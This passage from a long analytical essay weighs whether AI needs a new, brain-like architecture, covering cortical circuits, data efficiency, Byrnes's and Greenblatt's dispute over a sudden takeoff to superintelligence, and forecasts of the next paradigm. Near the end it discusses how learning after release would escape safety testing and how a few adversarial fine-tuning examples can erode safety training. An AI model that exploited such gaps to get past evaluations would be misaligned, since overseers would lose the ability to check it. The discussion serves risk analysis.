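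Unequal counts don't refute the idea of a common circuit, however, because a circuit can come in several sizes. *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* proposes that a layer is thicker where it has more work to do. Detailed maps of small pieces of mouse cortex show many similarities in wiring, which *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics* regards as enormous support for a common circuit. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* considers it an open question whether the same circuit extends across species.

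The unified theory covers only the sensory regions, because there is evidence that the frontal cortex performs different computations. This exception is a problem for the scaling argument, since the frontal cortex does much of the brain's planning. Even if the cortex were perfectly uniform, that would not explain how evolution first produced a circuit worth enlarging.

### Five changes of architecture

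In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) propose five transitions in the history of animal minds, each a change in computational architecture, beginning with the first nervous systems. They use "computational architecture" to mean a nervous system's basic operations, its forms of representation and memory, and above all its control flow, the routes information takes from the senses to action.

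| Architecture | Example | How information flows | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | Hydra | A diffuse net links nearby sensors and muscles | Fast coordination of a larger body; habituation and simple associations |
| Centralized | Flatworm | A brain combines the senses and sends out commands, mostly in one direction | Complex bodies with limbs; learning that combines several senses; generalization |
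| Recurrent | Insects | Later stages feed back into earlier ones | Working memory; linking events separated in time; selective attention |
| Laminated | Birds, mammals | Several looping systems process the same information in parallel | Prediction over several timescales; reuse of old circuits for new functions |
| Reflective | Humans | The brain represents its own control flow and can change it | Learning how to approach a task; efficient use of symbolic language |

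For instance, a laminated brain can choose a goal in one loop while another loop refines the movement needed to reach it. With practice, control of the movement shifts partly from the cortex to the cerebellum. Reflection goes further by letting a person learn a better procedure for a whole class of problems and explain it to someone else.

These changes need not have been the leaps that critics of scaling expect. Barron and colleagues write that "Major transitions do not need to be sudden, or inevitable, or dramatic." Natural selection can't favor a design for what distant descendants will do with it, so each transition must have been useful at the time. They attribute this early advantage to efficiency, since a recurrent network saves energy by reusing the same neurons in several passes where a one-way network would need extra layers. The first animals with recurrent brains may have only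 done the same things as their ancestors with less energy. New abilities evolved later because the new wiring allowed them.

The transformer's larger benefits also came only with later scaling. But Barron and colleagues offer their account only as a possible explanation, since brains don't fossilize. Engineers, unlike evolution, can also keep working for years on a design that is worse than its rivals, then release it once it is better. Slow change in brains is therefore poor evidence that AI architectures must change slowly.

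### The gap between human and animal minds

The last of the five transitions is the most disputed. *Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) argues that human and animal minds differ in kind because only people reason about relations between relations. A preschool child sees that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although the two pairs look nothing alike. On this account, animals notice relations they can perceive, but they don't represent the roles in a relation separately from whatever fills them. A person who understands "John loves Mary" represents the lover as a role, and can put Mary in that role to understand "Mary loves John".

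Several species seem to pass tests of this ability. In one, an animal sees a pair such as AA and must choose BB over CD, or sees EF and must choose GH over JJ. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass just by estimating how varied each display is and choosing the one that matches. An experiment by Fagot and others supports them. Two baboons and two people learned the task with displays of 16 icons, either all alike or all different. The researchers then cut the sample display to two icons. This hardly affected the people, but the baboons fell to chance when the two icons differed, while doing as well as before when the icons matched.

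Entropy, a measure of variety, explains the pattern. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4 bits, two different icons have 1 bit, and identical icons have none, however many there are. An animal that judges variety will therefore struggle to tell two different icons from two identical ones. Two baboons are a very small sample, though Penn and colleagues cite similar results with pigeons.

The gap may look sharp partly because of which species happened to survive. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), a reply published with Penn and colleagues' article, attributes the apparent discontinuity to the extinction of all our close relatives. Penn and colleagues accept that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps, so intermediate minds must have existed. If *Homo erectus*, with its estimated 62 billion neurons, were still alive, the change might look gradual.

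*Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) argues that a general increase in capacity explains the human advantage better than any special mechanism. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example of how this could work. To recognize the pattern ABAB, an animal has to hold at least four items in memory. An animal that can hold only three will always fail, so the capacity to hold one more looks like a new ability. Some of the apparently sudden abilities of language models arose in the same way.

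Culture offers another explanation that requires no new circuit. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) that human brilliance comes from sharing information across communities and generations. *Taking symbols for granted?* (Lupyan, 2008) suggests that external symbol systems may have produced the gap that Penn and colleagues describe. Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy make the strongest claim, that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would think much like other great apes.

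Archaeological evidence gives some support to the cultural explanation. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* found that sequences of marks made by hunter-gatherers required about as much information capacity as the earliest protocuneiform, which appeared more than 30,000 years later and was the forerunner of writing in Mesopotamia. People apparently had the mental capacity for such a system long before they developed writing, so the delay probably had social causes.

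Penn and colleagues reply that language and culture can't fully explain human intelligence, because an ape that reasoned about causes and rivals' intentions would benefit even if it couldn't share its conclusions. They are right that culture needs brains able to absorb it. But the achievements that separate modern people from people 40,000 years ago came with little change in the brain. The parallel in AI is a fixed architecture that becomes far more capable through better training data, tools and cooperation.

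### How much data a person needs

In June 2026, Patel quantified his Skeptic's 2023 complaint that language models learn too slowly. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he assumes that a person hears or reads 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 210 million words over 18 years of 16 waking hours a day. He estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Twenty trillion tokens would be about 100,000 times a person's total, and 200 trillion would be about a million times.

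The two learners end up with different skills. A language model learns dozens of languages and a good deal of law, medicine and programming, which no person could do in 18 years. Since about 2022, language models have also predicted text better than people do. The ratio therefore overstates how much data a model would need just to match one adult's knowledge, though surely not by a factor of 100,000.

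Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, so perhaps the brain learns quickly because it is huge. It has 100 trillion or more synapses, the connections between neurons, and Patel guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters. He argues that size can't close the gap, using the law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. When a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and training tokens, the parameter term is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data term. With infinitely many parameters, the parameter term would vanish, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old value without changing the loss. That would cut the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. A model 20 times larger, roughly the size of the brain by Patel's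 figures, would cut the data needed by a factor of only 4.5.

Patel rounds the limit to ten and concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. The limit depends on the law's exponents, and the exponents fitted to transformers in the Olmo Hybrid study would raise it to about 18. It also assumes that parameters and data are balanced, but developers often train smaller models on extra data because they are cheaper to run. For a model with a tenth of the best number of parameters and ten times the tokens, the same formula gives a maximum saving of about 200-fold. This is still far below 100,000, so Patel's conclusion holds for this scaling law. But nobody has tested the law anywhere near infinite size, and it describes loss on text, a measure on which people do badly.

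### What people bring to the task

*dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, replies that most comparisons are between an experienced person and a network that starts from nothing. It cites an experiment in which Dubey and others hid familiar cues in a simple video game by turning objects into plain blocks, disguising the ladders and adding distractions. When the main visual cues were hidden together, players took over 20 minutes to finish the game, up from less than two. Much of their earlier speed had come from knowing what ladders and keys are for.

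Some of this knowledge might have evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Patel objects that the genome is too small to contain a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, but it is closer to 750 megabytes, because each of its 3 billion letters needs only two bits. Most of it has nothing to do with the brain, and leading models take up terabytes. The genome could still specify a good learning procedure, a useful initial layout, and drives such as curiosity that direct a child's attention. In AI, these correspond to the design choices researchers make before training, so if evolution does explain part of what children know, a better learning algorithm for AI is more plausible.

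The senses provide far more data than words do, but estimates of how much differ enormously. Patel puts the total from all of a child's senses at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. The LessWrong essay estimates that the optic nerves carry about 12 million bits of distinct information a second from both eyes, or 2.4 × 10^15 bits over the 200 million seconds that a 12-year-old has spent awake. A training set of 40 trillion tokens, at 4 bits each, contains 1.6 × 10^14 bits. By this count the child has received 15 times as much data as the model, instead of less.

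Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher who draws on neuroscience, replied in the comments that people born blind are about as intelligent as everyone else, even though vision, as he recalled, supplies over 99% of sensory data. This is a good argument if he is right about the share. The essay's appendix gives a rough guess that the other senses together supply about as much data as vision, in which case a blind child loses only half. A bigger problem is that visual data is redundant, since one second of looking at a wall is much like the next, and nobody knows how much of the data a child learns from.

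Choosing what to learn might help too. In theory, a learner who asks the right questions can need far fewer examples, possibly few enough to explain the whole gap. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* argues that this is unlikely in practice, because what children choose to explore doesn't look especially informative.

### Fast learning after slow training

A trained language model can also learn quickly. It can often pick up a new notation from one example in its prompt, or use unfamiliar software after reading the manual once. The LessWrong essay compares this to a child who remembers the word "zebra" after hearing it once, because the child has already learned from years of experience what an animal is. If pretraining corresponds to childhood, the fair comparison is between an adult and a trained model.

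Patel's best reply is that a pretrained model needs far more instruction than a person to master a new skill permanently. Developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples and grading rules, and the model may attempt each practice problem hundreds or thousands of times. An educated adult doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. Learning within a prompt can't replace this training because it doesn't last, and skills that require long practice may not fit in a prompt.

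Byrnes proposes a fairer test, in which a general learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then 30 hours of driving lessons. He says no existing algorithm would then be able to drive like a person. The essay's author sees a 60% chance that an existing method could do it with a much larger network and about two years of varied driving experience.

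EfficientZero V2 learns a simulator of its surroundings, tries out actions there before it acts, and reanalyses old experience as it improves. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human reference score on 15. It did badly on games where rewards are rare, scoring 100 on Private Eye against about 70,000 for people. Data efficiency evidently depends a great deal on the task, and an artificial learner can already match people on some narrow ones, though it uses more computation for every moment of real experience.

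### Whether AI needs to learn like a brain

The human brain shows that a system running on about 25 watts can become generally intelligent after encountering a few hundred million words, far fewer than today's models are trained on. The senses, inborn drives or a different training procedure could account for much of this difference, so it doesn't follow that today's models need a better architecture.

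AI can also achieve a lot without this efficiency, as its recent mathematical results show. Patel explains that nobody would pay to train a person who had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer, but a company can afford to train a model this way because it trains the model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. The shortage of data matters more where practice is slow or expensive. People learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours, while robots still can't do complex, open-ended work after training on millions of hours of demonstrations.

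How suddenly a more efficient learner would arrive depends on what current models lack. According to the LessWrong essay, they probably lack a handful of familiar components, such as learned simulators and replay of old experience, most of which require extra compute. Developers could add these one at a time. Byrnes expects a different kind of algorithm that could be trained on a single gaming chip. Another commenter thinks a working prototype could appear at any time and reach the largest models within a year, as reinforcement learning on checkable problems did during 2025. According to Patel, the leading companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency.

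## Arguments and forecasts about an undiscovered approach

Nobody can test a design that doesn't exist yet, so people who expect one have to argue from brains, the history of AI and how research usually goes. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), Steven Byrnes makes the most detailed argument that such a design would bring a sudden jump. "Foom" is slang for a very fast rise to superintelligence. Byrnes expects a new paradigm in which AI would learn much as the human brain does, and he hopes nobody finds it soon because he thinks it would be extremely dangerous.

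He uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every domain. It needn't know everything at the start. If its training had never covered cryptocurrency, it might spend a day reading about the subject and playing with the code, and then understand it better than any human expert.

His argument has four steps:

1. LLMs will never become superintelligent, whatever data, training or software developers add.
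2. The human brain shows that a fairly simple and much more powerful way of learning exists.
3. An AI that learns this way will do nothing impressive that LLMs can't already do until its developers have nearly finished it.
4. Once it does something impressive, superintelligence will therefore be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away, and at most about two years by the calendar.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario in which LLMs come to automate AI research, closing the same gap takes millions of person-years. At the fast end of Byrnes's range, a single training run could take an AI from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within a week.

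This doesn't require the AI to improve itself. Byrnes explains why with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the growth rate of intelligence equals the effort to improve it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. People who expect a rapid takeoff from LLMs usually think that the difficulty is high and rising, but that AIs doing research will make the effort rise even faster. Byrnes thinks the difficulty will be low once someone has the right method, so a small team would be enough.

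### Whether LLMs will fall short

*Foom & Doom 1* asserts that LLMs will never reach general intelligence, but doesn't defend the claim. As an example of something LLMs can't do, it gives writing a business plan, founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help. A commenter objected that hardly any people can do this either. Byrnes, who wrote the post, replied that he meant to show how much more capable AI could become, not to define general intelligence.

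Byrnes gave more of his reasons a year later in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (Byrnes, 2026). In pretraining, a model learns to produce whatever people wrote in a given context, and it learns something from every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the answer was right, so it gets orders of magnitude less information from an hour of computing time. Byrnes contrasts this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing itself and surpassed centuries of human knowledge within days. He argues that LLMs absorb what people have already worked out, and that reinforcement learning only adjusts it a little at the end.

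A small amount of information can still make a large difference to what a model can do. Byrnes himself gives the example of a problem that takes 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time solves it once in 10^20 attempts on average. If reinforcement learning raises that to 95%, the model solves it 36% of the time. Byrnes fairly denies that this is a genuinely new way to reach a solution, but the model can now solve a problem that was hopeless before. Another commenter pointed out that general reasoning habits may take very little information to describe and matter far more than most of the facts a model memorizes.

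The mathematical results of 2026 are the obvious test of Byrnes's claim. He answers that mathematicians can absorb the proofs quickly because they already have the concepts. He compares reading such a proof to learning a stranger's name, and contrasts it with building modern number theory from nothing, which took human mathematicians 200 years. The distinction is real, but it means almost no single result could count against his claim, since most human proofs also add a small new idea to familiar material.

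It is harder to say whether an LLM could keep building on its own discoveries. A company could let a model gather experience, then train the next version on it. Byrnes expects that the model would lock in its mistakes, make more mistakes because of them and gradually get worse. In the simplest case, where a model trains on unfiltered samples of its own writing, it would learn nothing because it already predicts them as well as anything could. But experiments, proof checkers and human reviewers can sort good work from bad, and that sorting adds information the model didn't have. Reinforcement learning already depends on this in mathematics and programming. It is unknown whether it can work in fields where checking is slow or a matter of judgment.

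By early 2026, Byrnes had stopped saying that LLMs would plateau. He explained that chess programs keep getting better at chess without becoming generally intelligent. He also conceded that LLMs had become more powerful than he would have guessed. That summer he still held that they lack a certain human ability to figure things out, "not now and not ever", but admitted that he struggled to turn this into concrete predictions. He is confident that LLMs will never invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonize the galaxy, but that prediction can't be tested for some time. Cotra and Denain found an acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which doesn't support his view, though a lower loss can't rule out a missing ability either.

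### Whether the brain has a simple secret

Byrnes describes the human cortex as about 100 million copies of one small unit, which start out more or less random and learn everything from experience. The plan for the brain has to fit into a small genome, and evolution had little time to change that plan after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain design later invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that the brain's learning method must be fairly simple and that researchers haven't found it. The uniformity of the cortex is less certain than he suggests, especially in the frontal regions, according to the research on neurons and circuits discussed earlier.

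Byrnes also guesses, based on his views about what the brain computes, that human-level AI could be trained from scratch on something like one gaming chip, with a thousandth of the compute used for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, so this would be 2 × 10^22, a thirtieth of Chinchilla's. Ten of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips could do that much arithmetic in about 23 days at full speed. A commenter put the brain's activity over a lifetime at roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOPs, 15 times Byrnes's figure. That much compute cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030, so thousands of organizations could still afford it.

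If such a method existed, a company would have a huge financial reason to find it. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, and the record of other technologies confirms this. He cites Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases as profitable ideas that came late. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove despite a million-dollar prize. It was proved with AI in November 2026. The example still shows that a valuable result can stay out of reach for more than 160 years, but the use of AI in the proof fits poorly with his prediction that LLMs will help find the next paradigm only as ordinary research tools do.

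Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wrote the most thorough reply in the comments. He doubts that a simple method would be quick to develop. He argues that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, but reaching today's models still took many years of research. He also thinks the brain is considerably more complicated than an LLM. Even if a very different kind of AI arrives, he thinks it is more likely than not to be unlike the brain.

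Another commenter suggested that the brain's method might combine 20 innovations. Evolution works by small steps, so each one must have been useful when it appeared, and researchers who had found only some of them should already have a working but weaker AI. The commenter conceded that one of the 20 might provide most of the value. Someone else compared the task to copying a modern steam engine. Its inventors gradually improved cruder engines that worked, but a person who copies it one part at a time may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. This is a good reason not to assume that researchers will rediscover the brain's method gradually just because it evolved that way. The argument is weaker when researchers can test the parts in other machines, as AI researchers constantly do.

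Another objection is that several architectures, including xLSTM and Mamba, match the transformer without greatly exceeding it, which suggests that they all have the same bottleneck. Controlled tests of proposed successors likewise found gains of about 1.5 to 2 times. But these designs all learn by predicting text, so the results provide strong evidence against an easy gain from rearranging the network and very little evidence about a different way of learning.

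### Whether weaker versions would come first

Imitation makes LLMs useful early, because they can reproduce human knowledge long before they can extend it. Byrnes argues that a brain-like system would have to reach human understanding from scratch, like AlphaZero, and that a system able to do this could go further with a little more work. For example, he says that children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one together, as the creators of Nicaraguan Sign Language did, but an LLM trained on no grammatical text wouldn't.

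Until very late in its development, the new approach would look like a minor branch of AI with a few enthusiasts and some niche uses. Investors and governments would ignore it because LLMs would be better at everything people cared about. Byrnes expects the developers wouldn't release an early version, since their engineers' time would be better spent improving it.

Greenblatt replies that somebody would first build a worse version of the new method and combine it with LLMs. The human brain doesn't learn by imitating trillions of words, but a modified version of its learning method probably could, and spending 10^26 FLOPs on imitating the best available data would probably improve it. Developers would do this because it would be profitable sooner. The new method would then become one more component of the existing trend, perhaps making it steeper.

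Byrnes thinks copying what people say would interfere with learning. Suppose Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand. She asks what he means and learns from his answer. If a module in her brain made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations, she would sound knowledgeable but understand less. Byrnes accepts that predicting what Bob would say is useful, but calls that a different kind of learning. He also doubts that the brain has other parts worth adding to an LLM, since researchers already know most of them. Greenblatt replied that, whatever the learning is called, a system that benefits from human data in any form will progress more gradually through the human range.

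The cases on record support Greenblatt. The first AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself, and a later version learned without human games. Developers of recurrent memories have mostly added them to transformers instead of replacing the transformer entirely. These cases don't show that every new method can be combined with the old one, but developers have a strong incentive to try.

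Byrnes's claim also depends partly on how he defines the starting point. He measures from when the new approach does something that LLMs can't, so as LLMs improve, that point comes later and less remains to be done. An approach that had to outdo the models of late 2026 before anyone noticed it would already be very capable, which makes a short final stretch more plausible. Strong AI would also be widespread by then, and the new approach's lead over it would be smaller than its lead over people.

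Byrnes has compared LLMs to the older Go programs and the next paradigm to AlphaGo, while calling the analogy imperfect. Greenblatt pointed out that, if the analogy held, LLMs would first automate a large share of human work, and then the new approach would overtake the best people over a year or two, using enormous compute. That change would be fast, but a large company would be making it, and others could see it happening.

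### How much compute the human range takes

Greenblatt uses AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, to estimate the gap between skilled and superhuman performance. He measures skill in standard deviations among the 100,000 to a million people who play Go seriously. A skilled player might be 2 standard deviations above the median, the best player in the world about 4.5, and a strongly superhuman program 7.5.

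Between the 15th and 40th hour of training, one version of the program rose from about the level of the thousandth-best player to slightly above the best. It gained about 1.9 standard deviations for a little under three times the compute, a rate of more than 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase. Gains within one training run can look misleadingly fast, so Greenblatt settles on a rate of 2 to 4. At that rate, the 5.5 standard deviations from skilled to strongly superhuman would take 24 to 560 times as much compute. He gives a rounder range of 30 to 300.

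For more general AI, he expects each tenfold increase in compute to add only about 1.2 standard deviations by the time systems match the best people. At that rate, the same gain would take about 38,000 times the compute. A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 essay noted that Go is a poor guide anyway, because few other domains let a program practice so quickly on a perfect copy of the real task.

Whether these factors would slow anyone down depends on how much compute they multiply. If Byrnes is right that human-level AI needs only 2 × 10^22 FLOPs, then 300 times as much is still less than a third of the compute used to train GPT-4. Even 38,000 times as much is only about 40 times GPT-4's, which the largest companies could probably supply from data centers they already have. So the AlphaGo Zero estimate, on its own, is only weak evidence against Byrnes's view.

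Greenblatt, however, thinks the first version to match top experts might need a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime. By the commenter's figure for a lifetime, that is 3 × 10^26 FLOPs. Improving by another 3 standard deviations at his slower rate would multiply the compute by about 300, to roughly 10^29 FLOPs, or 5,000 times GPT-4's training compute. Nobody could soon pay for that much compute, so progress would have to wait for more chips or better algorithms. He therefore expects someone with a large cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

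Their disagreement about speed is therefore largely about how inefficient the first working version would be. Byrnes says he can't think of any obstacle that would let a system do impressive things yet keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. If developers did get stuck, they could look for help in 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works. Greenblatt says the obstacle is making the system efficient, and thinks it possible but unlikely that everything would work once someone had the outline. New AI methods have usually been inefficient at first. The transformer, for example, improved for years through better data, training and engineering, though its basic design hardly changed.

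Byrnes took up that comparison in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which he wrote after Greenblatt's reply. In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, he says that the long series of improvements to LLMs is partly a misreading of the record. He says the real improvements come from LLMs' dependence on huge amounts of data and compute, so a learner without that dependence wouldn't need them. Better training data has contributed a lot since 2019, which supports him to some extent. But his argument removes one known source of delay without showing that a brain-like system would have none of its own.

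The two sides' timelines overlap. Byrnes allows up to two years, and one participant who argued for a slower takeoff in the same discussion gave six months to a few years. The more important difference is what people would see beforehand. Greenblatt argues that expensive and useful early versions would give warning, while Byrnes argues that there would be nothing to see. In Byrnes's view, tens of thousands of groups could also soon afford to train such a system.

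### Yudkowsky and Christiano

The dispute is older than LLMs. Eliezer Yudkowsky long argued that a small group might build an AI that went from unimpressive to superintelligent within months or less. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano answered him in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, and the two debated it at length in 2021. Christiano mainly argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very profitable, and companies will have invested heavily in it. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it ever doubled in a single year.

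Byrnes reaches Yudkowsky's conclusion for a different reason. In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky put great weight on AI becoming better than people at AI research and then improving itself. Byrnes thinks that misses the critical part, because an AI that good at research must already have the general competence that makes it dangerous. In his view, self-improvement would only shorten the final part of a very short period.

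Greenblatt's argument is close to Christiano's, and he stresses that it doesn't require LLMs to lead all the way to superintelligence. AI's growth into an industry with enormous budgets has supported Christiano's view so far. Byrnes can reply that this is the history of LLMs, and that it is weak evidence about a method that would matter precisely because it didn't need such budgets.

### When a new paradigm might arrive

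Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026) that needing a new paradigm wouldn't put general AI far in the future. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something can be expected to last about as long as it already has. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a median wait of nine more years for an equally revolutionary advance, and a 25% chance that it will take three years or less.

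Alexander prints no formula, but the usual one reproduces his figures:

P(wait longer than t) = T / (T + t)

The formula follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the interval between two advances. If T is the time since the last advance and a fraction u of the interval has passed, the whole interval is T/u long and the remaining wait is T/u − T. That wait is longer than t whenever u is less than T/(T + t). Since u is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, the probability of waiting longer than t is T/(T + t). This probability is one half when t = T and three quarters when t = T/3.

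Alexander applies the rule to the transformer and to deep learning. The table adds two later landmarks from his own list.

| Last comparable advance | Years before 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 1.3 years | 4 years | 12 years |
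| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |

The forecast depends mostly on which past advance one considers comparable. Reasoning models brought the largest acceleration recorded in Epoch AI's index, and counting them as a separate paradigm gives a median of two years instead of nine.

The rule also does badly just after an advance. In 2018, one year after the transformer, it would have given an 89% chance of another equally revolutionary design by 2026, and most people would say none came. In 2016, it would have given a 14% chance of something as important as deep learning arriving within a year, and the transformer arrived in 2017. Neither result refutes a rule meant for random moments, but they show how little it reflects the state of the field. Its median forecast also moves two years later with each year that passes without a breakthrough, from 2035 if one asks in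 2026 to 2043 if one asks in 2030.

Alexander treats the result as an upper bound on the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate and AI will soon add to it. But the extra researchers may only offset the increasing difficulty of the problems, as he says they usually have in the past. The next revolutionary advance also may not be the one required for general AI, and the wait will be longer if two or three are required.

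Despite these doubts, his modest conclusion still holds that someone who thinks LLMs have hit a dead end has no good reason to be confident that general AI is many decades away. In 2025, Byrnes guessed 5 to 25 years, which is close to the middle half of Alexander's distribution, 3 to 27 years. They disagree much more about what would happen once the new paradigm arrived.

### Where a successor would start

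Alexander also expects a new paradigm to start wherever LLMs stop working and to continue at the same rate. He argues that the leading companies won't risk a new approach while scaling still works. If it stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have, and then progress will resume. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but most of that time went into scaling up, and the companies have already built the data centers.

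The events of 2024 and 2025 are close to a test of Alexander's prediction. When OpenAI's pretraining stalled, reasoning models kept the company's overall progress going without a visible pause, roughly as predicted. But the rate of progress on Epoch AI's index more than doubled.

Gundlach and colleagues measured a steeper curve for the transformer than for the LSTM, so the transformer doesn't fit "the same rate" either. The LSTM had not reached a dead end when the transformer replaced it. If the next design also has a steeper curve, Alexander's own point about data centers is a reason to expect a jump.

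OpenAI and LeCun's company are already pursuing alternatives while LLMs keep improving, so the claim that nobody will do this is also too strong. Such projects could produce something better than LLMs before LLMs stall. A sensible first guess is that a successor would continue the current trend, but the two closest precedents both changed the trend's slope.

### What researchers and company leaders expect

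A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published the best-known survey on scaling in March 2025. The panel asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield artificial general intelligence. Of 475 respondents, about two thirds of them academics, 76% said it was unlikely or very unlikely.

That is a large majority, but the question doesn't define which approaches count as current, so respondents may have meant different things by "unlikely". Someone who thought LLMs needed reinforcement learning on top of pretraining and someone who thought they needed replacing could both have given that answer. Respondents also answered before most of the progress in reasoning models. People who chose to respond may also differ from those who didn't, and most academics can't work with the largest models.

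Company leaders disagree about how far scaling will go. In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, and guessed that a system able to learn like a person was 5 to 20 years away. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that developers must push scaling as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key part of general AI and might be all of it. But he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be necessary.

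Dario Amodei of Anthropic has the most confidence in the existing approach. In February 2026, he told Patel that he still believed, as he had since 2017, that compute, data and a scalable objective matter far more than clever techniques. He gave a 90% chance that what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" will exist within ten years.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, bet in 2026 that a new architecture will be found that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. Estimates from training transformers and LSTMs side by side put that earlier gain at a factor of dozens at small compute budgets and hundreds at larger ones, far more than any published successor to the transformer has shown. His bet is compatible with Amodei's forecast, because a much better architecture may exist even if transformers could reach the same abilities with more compute.

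These leaders know about experiments that outsiders haven't seen, and their opinions affect what gets funded, so a statement like Altman's is decent evidence that OpenAI is looking for a new architecture, but much weaker evidence that there is one to find. All four men run companies whose value depends on the answer, and employees of the leading companies misjudged in 2024 how much progress lay ahead, despite their inside knowledge. The four statements and the survey don't cover whether a new architecture would bring a gradual gain or a jump.

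### AI as the inventor of its successor

AI systems, rather than human researchers, may find the next approach. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. A METR staff member quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase says better use of compute already seems to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

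AI has found mathematical ideas that people had missed for decades, but a proof is much easier to check than an architecture. A computer can verify a proof step by step, whereas somebody has to train a new architecture at several sizes to find out whether it scales better. Small tests can mislead, as they did for the Evolved Transformer, which was designed by an automated search. Unlike that search, today's models can reason about why a design should work, so they should waste fewer experiments, but they will still need enough compute to run the necessary ones.

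Byrnes doesn't expect LLMs to discover the next paradigm, and he thinks that if they did, the world afterward would be just as dangerous. A commenter was more reassured, because LLMs would presumably have to surpass human researchers first. In that case, the new paradigm would arrive in a world that AI had already changed a great deal, and people would have had some practice in dealing with AI. This is reassuring only if LLMs must be better than people at research in general. A model that was superhuman at mathematics and programming but mediocre elsewhere might be able to find a better learning algorithm.

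Attempts to slow AI down could make a jump more likely. After OpenAI proposed basing shared limits on pretraining loss, Anthropic warned, according to Lorica, that companies under such a limit would have reason to get more out of reinforcement learning and could use the time to find better training methods. If they weren't allowed to use those methods at full scale, the improvements would accumulate, and the first large training run after the limit ended would include all of them.

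## How systems built on a new architecture could differ from earlier ones

A system built on a new architecture could be different in kind from transformers even if its scores were the same, or it could behave much as they do while scoring far higher. The architecture could affect whether a system keeps learning after release, whether people can read its reasoning, where its motives come from and whether it might be conscious. Training or the software around the model could also change each of these.

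### Learning after release

When a company releases a language model today, the model's parameters stop changing. The company may collect conversations and train a new version on them, but it can test that version before anyone uses it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that safety testing depends on this separation between training and use. A government institute that checks a model for dangerous abilities tests the same model that users will get. If the model kept learning in use, a thousand customers who each ran a copy for a month would end up with a thousand different systems, none of which the institute had tested.

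Ordinary learning could also accidentally damage safety training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on as few as ten adversarial examples compromised a model's safety, and even harmless instruction datasets weakened it. The decline may be sudden. In one account, safety holds throughout a region of possible parameter values and collapses at its edge, so a system could pass one monthly check and fail badly before the next.

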